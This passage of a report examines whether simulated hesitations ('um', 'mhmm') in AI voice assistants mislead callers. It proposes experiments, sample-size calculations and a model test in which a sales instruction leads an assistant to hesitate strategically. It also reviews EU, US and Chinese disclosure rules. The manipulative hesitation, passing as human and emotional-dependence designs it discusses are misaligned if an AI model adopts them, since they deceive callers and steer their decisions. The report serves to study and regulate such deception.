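*UMAI* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, a recent speech recogniser, correctly transcribed only 704 of the 3,072 "uh"s and "um"s marked in a speech benchmark's English recordings, or 22.9 per cent. A tester who used its transcripts would miss more than three-quarters of these fillers, and the rest would be a misleading sample if the software dropped some kinds more than others. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has no setting for keeping fillers. Users can prompt it to keep them, but *Automatic Speech Recognition for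 Non-Native English* (2025) warns that this often makes it add words that nobody said.

Specialised tools can help testers detect fillers such as "um". *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper that transcribes speech verbatim, and *UMAI* describes a way to recover missing fillers from the recogniser's internal states. If a developer's system writes a script before speaking it, the tester can count the fillers in the script. Otherwise, someone should listen to at least a sample of the audio. Even a perfect transcript doesn't show how callers interpreted the fillers.

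### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safety tests for the full-duplex voice models that the company released in July. One category is emotional reliance, or unhealthy emotional dependence on the model, where higher scores mean safer responses. On difficult prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor scored 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant. On OpenAI's synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 and its predecessor scored 0.72. OpenAI suggests that failures with real users can be subtler because their conversations are longer and more ambiguous.

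OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to get the models to impersonate someone, scam and manipulate users, or otherwise misbehave. It reports that, by default, the models mostly complied with its impersonation policy. These tests come closer to the harms of simulated hesitation than a test of factual accuracy would. But the card lists no separate test of hesitations or backchannels, although OpenAI advertised the "mhmm"s as a feature. A model could use hesitations to seem caring without saying anything that a test of emotional reliance would count as unsafe.

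### An experiment with callers

To find out whether hesitations deceive people, researchers need to play an assistant with hesitations to one group and the same assistant without hesitations to another. For the travel insurer, the test could run as follows.

1. Record the assistant answering common questions, and have people mark its hesitations from the audio.
2. Make a fluent version with the same words and the same voice, and another with a silence of equal length in place of each "um".
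3. Assign callers to the versions at random, and tell half of those who hear each version that the assistant is automated.
4. Have callers choose a policy using the assistant's answers, a few of which are wrong, and pay them more for a better choice.
5. Have the assistant ask for a personal detail that it doesn't need.
6. Ask callers afterwards what they thought they were talking to, how human it seemed and why it had paused.

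The silent version shows whether an effect comes from the "um" or the wait. If callers think the assistant is looking something up whenever it is slow, the delay misleads them and removing the "um" won't help. People speak more slowly around a filler, so cutting one out of a recording may leave an odd rhythm, and listeners could react to that instead of the missing filler. If the system can keep the words the same, generating each version from scratch is easier than editing a recording.

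Researchers should use several voices and several sets of answers. Many of the experiments described earlier used only one or two voices. Adding participants to such an experiment makes the result more precise for those voices, but doesn't show whether hesitation has the same effect with other voices.

One wrong answer might be that a policy covers skiing. Callers can accept this or spend a minute of their paid time checking the policy document. The researchers record how often callers check right and wrong answers. If an "um" makes callers check everything more often, it has lowered their trust without helping them spot mistakes. If it makes them check less, a company might gain from it at the customer's expense.

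The unnecessary detail could be a date of birth, for an insurance policy that costs the same at any age. A careful caller would ask why the insurer wants to know. Some participants will make up a date, so recording whether they refuse is safer than treating every answer as a real disclosure. Researchers don't need to keep the dates.

Researchers should ask "Was that a person?" after the policy choice, because the question makes people consider a possibility they may not have thought of. They could first have callers describe the conversation in their own words, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and see whether they write "she" or "it". They should also note who asks during the call whether the assistant is a machine, and the assistant should answer truthfully, even to callers who were not told at the start. Withholding the notice requires ethical approval and perhaps a legal exemption for research,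 and the researchers should tell everyone the truth afterwards.

### How many people the experiment needs

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, comparing two equal groups requires about

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

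where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level, 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power, and d is the size of the effect, measured as in the experiments with corrected typos. Those experiments suggest plausible values, about 0.3 for the weaker effects in live chats and 0.6 for the greeting from a known chatbot. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| What the researchers want to detect | People per group |
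|---|---|
| A difference in ratings of d = 0.6 | 44 |
| A difference in ratings of d = 0.3 | 175 |
| The same difference, with a stricter threshold because there are four outcomes | 248 |
| A rise from 40 to 50 per cent in callers who accept a wrong answer | 385 |
| A drop in the effect from d = 0.6 without disclosure to d = 0.3 with it | 349 |

The third row allows for the experiment's four outcomes (identity judgments, humanlikeness, reliance and personal data). If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18.5 per cent. Testing each outcome at 1.25 per cent, a quarter of the original threshold, brings the overall chance back to about 5 per cent. The researchers can instead name one main outcome before they start.

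The last row is an interaction, meaning that disclosure changes the size of the cue's effect. To estimate it, researchers subtract one difference from another, each with its own random error. They would need almost 1,400 people for four groups, or about 2,100 for six groups if they add the silent version. With only 175 people per group, they could test whether hesitation matters among callers who know the assistant is automated, but could not say with much confidence whether disclosure had reduced the effect.

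A company also can't clear its assistant just because the result was not significant. With 175 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on d is about 0.21. Even if the two groups' averages were identical, the true effect of hesitation could still be d = 0.2. The company should decide in advance how large an effect would be acceptable, and show that the true effect is probably smaller.

### Checking when the model hesitates

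The experiment with callers shows how hesitations affect people. A separate test of the model can show whether it hesitates more when it is slow, unsure or wrong. The tester asks the assistant many questions and records whether it says "um", how long it takes to find the answer and whether the answer is right. To estimate how sure the model is, the tester can repeat each question and see how often the answer changes, as *MetaFaith* does.

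Next, the tester changes what the company stands to gain. She could tell the model to sell a more expensive policy in half of the runs and leave everything else the same, an idea borrowed from the pressure prompts in MASK. If hesitations reflect delay or uncertainty, this instruction should have little effect on how often the model hesitates when its answers are equally slow and reliable. This invented example shows the share of answers that might begin with "um".

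| | No sales instruction | Told to sell the expensive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer available at once | 5% | 40% |
| Answer needs a search | 45% | 50% |

Without the instruction, the "um" is a fairly good sign that the assistant is looking something up. The instruction makes the assistant hesitate nearly as often when it already has the answer, so callers can no longer rely on the "um". The tester should look at where the new hesitations fall. If they come just before the price of the expensive policy, they may make the price sound less rehearsed or make the assistant seem more reluctant to push a sale.

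This pattern would be suspicious, but it would not prove that anyone designed the assistant to manipulate customers. Human salespeople may hesitate before naming a high price because they find it awkward, and a model trained on recordings of their calls could have copied the habit.

Outsiders can do only part of this check. They can measure from a recording how long the assistant took to reply, but they can't tell whether it was searching for something or the developer had added a delay, as Google's engineers sometimes did with Duplex. A regulator would need the system's logs to tell the difference.

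### What would count as deception

Showing deception requires, at minimum, evidence that the hesitations cause more callers to believe something false. Some definitions also require intent, and a regulator using one of them would need evidence of the developer's purpose, such as internal messages about why it kept the "um"s.

| Result of adding hesitations | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| More callers think they spoke to a person | Deception about identity |
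| More callers think the assistant was searching when its answer was ready | Deception about what it was doing, even if callers knew it was a machine |
| Callers rate the assistant as more humanlike but hold no more false beliefs | Imitation, though it may still influence them |
| Callers doubt the answers that are in fact less reliable | A useful signal |
| Callers accept more wrong answers or give more personal data | Harm, but not deception unless a false belief explains it |

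Researchers therefore need to ask callers why they think the assistant paused. Otherwise, they could learn that an "um" made callers more trusting but not whether it deceived them. Callers could choose from several explanations, including a search, doubt about the answer, a slow connection and a sound added for effect. They should also be able to answer "I didn't notice" or "I don't know", because making them pick an explanation may create the belief the question is meant to measure.

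### Using AI judges instead of listeners

Recruiting hundreds of people for every update is expensive, so developers may prefer to have an AI model listen to the calls. Current audio models are not reliable enough to replace people. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) reports a test in which AI judges had to rely on the emotion in a speaker's voice because the words were identical. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro judged about 53 and 52 per cent of single items correctly. Their scores rose to 74 and 81 per cent when they compared two items, but a caller hears only one version of an assistant.

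Audio models used as judges may find an "um" especially difficult to detect because it is so short. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), audio models judged the overall speed of speech well but were weak on emphasis, which may fall on a single word. *ParaS2S* (2025) found that audio models also tended to infer vocal qualities from the speaker's words, so a judge might report hesitation in a fluently spoken "I'm not sure how to tell you this."

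Even a judge that detects every "um" may fail to measure deception. The scoring guide in *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) treats slight stammering as a flaw and reserves its top mark for speech without stutters, so a judge that followed it would mark a hesitant assistant down whether or not the hesitation misled anyone. Judges also disagree with one another. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), tone and rhythm influenced some models' safety ratings, but the direction of the effect depended on the model.

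Developers can use an AI judge to search thousands of calls for places where an assistant seems to hesitate before a sale or a request for personal data. They would first have to check the judge against people's ratings of the same recordings, and repeat the check whenever they change the assistant's voice. They could then play the flagged calls to listeners and ask why they think the assistant paused.

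## What disclosure rules require, and whether disclosure removes the effect

If tests show that callers take an assistant for a person, its developer can remove the hesitations, or keep them and tell callers they are talking to an AI. European Union law now usually requires the developer to tell them. Rules in the United States and China apply to fewer systems. Most of these rules address listeners' beliefs about who is speaking, so they do little about the other beliefs that hesitations can create.

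Suppose an AI agent calls a restaurant and says, "Hello, this is an AI assistant calling for Anna Novak. Um, do you have a table for two on Friday?" The waiter hands the phone to his manager, who did not hear the introduction.

### The duty to inform people in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems to let people know that they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It can be based outside the EU. In the example, the duty falls on the company that supplies the agent, not on Novak. If the company breached this duty, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses,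 the limit is whichever is lower.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission published them on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

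For phone calls, the Commission expects a spoken statement at the beginning, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant", which could describe a person. An agent that makes bookings must also say whom it is acting for. The agent must disclose that it is an AI if someone asks what it is or is likely to be confused.

A single notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including financial advice, insurance, health advice, complaints and AI companions. The travel insurer's assistant in the proposed experiment might therefore have to repeat its notice, while an assistant handling a restaurant booking normally would not.

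The manager is a harder case. According to the European Commission, the first interaction happens separately for each person, which suggests that the agent should tell her too that it is an AI. But the Commission also describes the minimum as one notice at the start of a session, and does not discuss a phone that changes hands. A provider could argue that the call is one session, so the first notice is enough. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the manager has not heard the notice. To follow it, the agent would have to detect a new voice, or a phrase such as "I'll get my manager", and repeat the notice.

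The Commission also applies the duty to agents that can interact with people while carrying out a task. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that this goes beyond the wording of the Act, which covers systems *intended* to interact with people. An agent built to phone restaurants is covered either way, but the difference could matter if someone asks a general-purpose agent to arrange an anniversary and it phones a florist without being told to.

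### Why a convincing voice weakens the "obvious" exception

A provider does not have to tell people they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The test comes from EU consumer law, which uses a similar imaginary person to judge whether advertisements are misleading. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". Its examples include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game.

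The provider must consider everyone likely to encounter the system. If they include children, elderly people or others who would find it harder to recognise an AI, the Commission says the provider cannot rely on the exception. General awareness that chatbots exist doesn't make it obvious that a particular system is one.

Whether disclosure is required also depends on an agent's speech patterns and on whether its voice sounds robotic or human. A developer who adds "um"s to make an agent pass for a person therefore weakens its own case for not disclosing that the agent is an AI. If the agent does pass for a person, the company has to disclose that it is an AI.

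A flat, robotic voice might not qualify for the exception either. Listeners in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues often mistook synthetic voices for people and people for machines, so a provider would struggle to show that an ordinary phone voice leaves almost no doubt. Once the agent has disclosed that it is an AI, Article 50(1) does not limit how often it says "um".

### An exemption for research

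The AI Act excludes systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell AI from humans in spoken conversation. The researchers do not have to tell participants that the voice is an AI, although research ethics and data protection law still apply.

This would allow a university that built an assistant for the experiment to run the test with callers described earlier, including the groups that receive no notice. The insurer could not withhold the notice from customers on its ordinary phone line and call that research, because the assistant would also be selling insurance. The separate exclusion for product development also does not cover testing a product in real-world conditions before its release.

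### When EU law could reach the "um" itself

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum under Article 50.

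According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, regardless of the developer's intentions. A voice model that learned from sales calls to hesitate before naming a high price could be covered. The Commission would not count incidental behaviour as purposefully manipulative if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

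The Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information. Whether an "um" counts as information is debatable, but a regulator could argue that it does if callers take it to mean the system is still searching. The Commission also lists altering someone's perception of time as a possible subliminal technique. Fillers can do this. In the Utrecht experiment, the robot seemed faster to children when it filled its delays. But the children could hear the fillers, even if they did not notice the effect, and making a wait feel shorter harms nobody.

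The requirement of significant harm rules out most everyday cases. If the agent's "um" persuaded the manager to offer Novak a better table, Article 5 would not apply. A regulator would have a stronger case against an investment firm whose voice agent pauses and says "um" before recommending a risky product, so that it seems to be weighing the customer's interests. If customers invested because of this and lost their savings, the regulator could argue that all the conditions were met. It would need evidence that the hesitation influenced their decisions, which the experiment with callers could provide.

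Telling customers at the start that the adviser was an AI might not protect the firm. The European Commission acknowledges in a footnote that deceptive techniques may distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and that the ban might then apply.

The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices could be easier to use, because it does not require significant harm, only that a practice be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in the wrong way, so a correct price given after a staged hesitation might count as misleading. But the directive protects consumers from businesses, so it would not help the restaurant manager, who is dealing with a customer's agent.

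### Rules in the United States

According to LegiList's *AB 410*, California's bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the intent is to deceive them about the content of the conversation in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, so it probably doesn't cover an AI agent that phones a restaurant.

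AB 410 was a bill to widen that law. According to BillTrack50, which lists it as dead, it would have required bots to disclose at first contact that they were bots, answer questions about their identity truthfully and not try to mislead users. The last requirement might have applied to an "um" that a developer added to make a bot pass for a person.

The California Legislature's *SB 243*, a newer law, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. In the EU, a provider must tell people they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious. Under both rules, adding convincing hesitations makes a notice more likely to be required. The National Law Review reports that SB 243 is in force and excludes customer service bots and stand-alone voice assistants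 that do not sustain a relationship.

The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado, Utah and Maine have similar disclosure requirements. Utah's general rule for consumer transactions, as amended in 2025, applies when a customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with an AI. The rule leaves out a lot of people, since most responses in *RealityTest* were not direct questions.

The main federal rule for phone calls concerns consent. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice on a call to a mobile phone. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it, but this doesn't tell the listener that the voice is an AI.

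California has a stricter rule for machines that dial automatically and play a recording. According to *AB 410*, the California Assembly's analysis of the failed bill of that name, an "unrecorded, natural voice" must first explain the call and ask whether the person agrees to hear the message. A synthetic voice could hardly satisfy this requirement, however human it sounds. But the rule was written for recordings, and it is unclear whether it covers an AI agent that composes each sentence during the call.

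### China's rules on emotional AI services

China regulates design more directly, through measures on humanlike interaction services that took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and other services without such interaction.

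A covered provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of this if they show signs of excessive dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, it must tell them how long they have been using the service. It must not manipulate users' emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm them, or design the service to control their psychology or make them dependent.

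These rules could apply to the companion app that told a man, "I... um... I'm so sorry" about his divorce. The hesitation alone would be legal, but if the company had tested several voices and kept the one that lonely users found hardest to leave, the "um" would be part of a design meant to create dependence. Fines are limited to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small amount for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

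Other Chinese rules cover synthetic speech more generally. Regulations that took effect in January 2023 apply to voice generation, among other technologies, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). They focus on the authenticity of content, including through labels, and do not address how a synthetic voice hesitates.

| Rule | What it governs | What it means for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
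| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Identity | It must tell the waiter that it is an AI, and probably the manager too |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Design, if it causes significant harm | Almost certainly nothing |
| California's bot law | Identity | Probably nothing, because it phones people |
| California's SB 243 | Identity, plus safety measures | Nothing, because it is not a companion |
| US federal call rules | Consent and who is responsible for the call | It must say who is calling, and may need consent to ring a mobile phone |
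| China's 2026 measures | Identity and design | Nothing, because it offers no emotional interaction |

### What people do when they are told

Disclosure can change customers' behaviour a great deal. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Luo, Tong and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which a financial services company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. The researchers randomly assigned customers to human callers or a voice chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed what it was. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent.

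Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Since the chatbot followed the same script either way, at least some of this was a reaction to the disclosure. We can't tell from the sales figures whether disclosure protected customers from a purchase they would have regretted or put them off a useful product.

The drop was smaller when disclosure came later and when customers had more experience with AI. Companies therefore have a financial reason to delay the notice, which explains why the EU requires it at the first interaction. The effect may be weaker now that many more people talk to AI systems regularly.

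Disclosure can also reduce cooperation that would benefit both sides. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. In each round, a player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they exploit each other. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and gave others false information. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bots were human. Those who knew they were playing a bot cooperated less, and did not change their minds as the bot kept cooperating.

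A notice doesn't always have such an effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written a message didn't significantly change its effect, even though almost all of them believed the label. These readers could judge the arguments for themselves, whereas the customers on the phone had to decide whether to trust the caller and could hang up.

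### What a notice leaves unchanged

None of these experiments varied hesitations. Luo and colleagues measured the effect of learning that a caller is a machine. That effect could be large even if an "um" had the same effect before and after the notice. The proposed experiment with callers would directly test whether the notice changes the effect of an "um".

The closest evidence suggests that a notice removes only part of the effect. When people knew they were talking to a chatbot, a corrected typo still made it seem more human, though by less than when they were unsure what it was. In Chen and Yao's experiments, people took hesitant replies as refusals even when the replies came from a robot.

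In the booking call, for example, "This is an AI assistant" corrects the waiter's belief that a person is calling, but he still doesn't know whether the agent's hesitations mean anything. Suppose he offers a table at nine, and the agent, which has instructions to accept any time before ten, replies, "Um... nine would be all right." He may think nine is inconvenient and look for something earlier.

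A notice at the start of a call is the same whether the assistant's next answer is right or wrong. It might make a caller more careful about everything the assistant says, but it doesn't show her which answer to check. This limits how far a notice can produce calibrated trust, which is one of the stated purposes of Article 50(1).

### Options for regulators

One notice at the start of a call is easy to give and to verify from a recording, and it corrects the false belief that matters most to many callers, that the voice is human. It is probably enough for most restaurant bookings. It fails when the phone changes hands or a caller misses the first few words, and it does not correct false beliefs about why the voice paused.

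Repeating the notice would help with the first two problems. New York's law on AI companions requires a notice at the start and at least every three hours after that. An earlier version of California's SB 243, summarised in a legislative analysis, required reminders at the same interval for any user who might be misled, but the final law requires them only for users known to be minors. Timed reminders suit companion apps, but a two-minute booking call would end before the first one. On phone calls, it would make more sense to repeat the notice when a new person joins or just before a payment. The main objection is that people stop noticing repeated warnings, which the European Commission calls "banner blindness". Even a user who has been told repeatedly that his companion is an AI may still think its hesitation expresses sympathy.

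An audibly artificial voice would disclose the AI throughout the call. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier propose passing AI voices through a ring modulator, a simple audio effect that gives speech the metallic sound of robots in old films. The restaurant manager would recognise it as soon as she took the phone, without the agent having to detect her. But people may find the sound unpleasant or harder to understand, and Google reported that people hung up on its early, stilted version of Duplex. The rule would also need an exception for people who use a synthetic voice because they have lost their own. Scammers would leave the effect out, so people who learned to rely on it might trust an unmodified voice too readily.

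Regulators could instead limit the cues, for example by allowing a system to hesitate only when it is waiting for information or is unsure of its answer. This is the only option that directly addresses the beliefs people still hold after seeing a notice. The example rule would forbid the "um" in the booking agent's first question, because the agent already knew what it wanted to ask. The rule would have to exclude delays that developers add on purpose, or they could justify any "um" by adding a pause after it. Inspectors would therefore need access to the system's logs. The rule would also need exceptions for fiction and for training tools such as the simulated pastor.

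A general limit is hard to justify because there is so little evidence that hesitations change what people do. A limit is easier to justify in sales, requests for personal data and companion apps, where a company can profit from a false impression and the person misled may lose money or become dependent. Regulators could first require companies in those areas to test whether their cues mislead people, then restrict the cues that do.

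The case against a further rule is that existing laws already cover fraud and many misleading sales practices, and that people may learn to ignore a machine's "um". A new rule could also become outdated quickly, because voice models change faster than legislation. But people learn from their mistakes only if they discover them, and a waiter who looks for an earlier table because an AI caller hesitated over nine o'clock will probably never find out that nine o'clock was fine.
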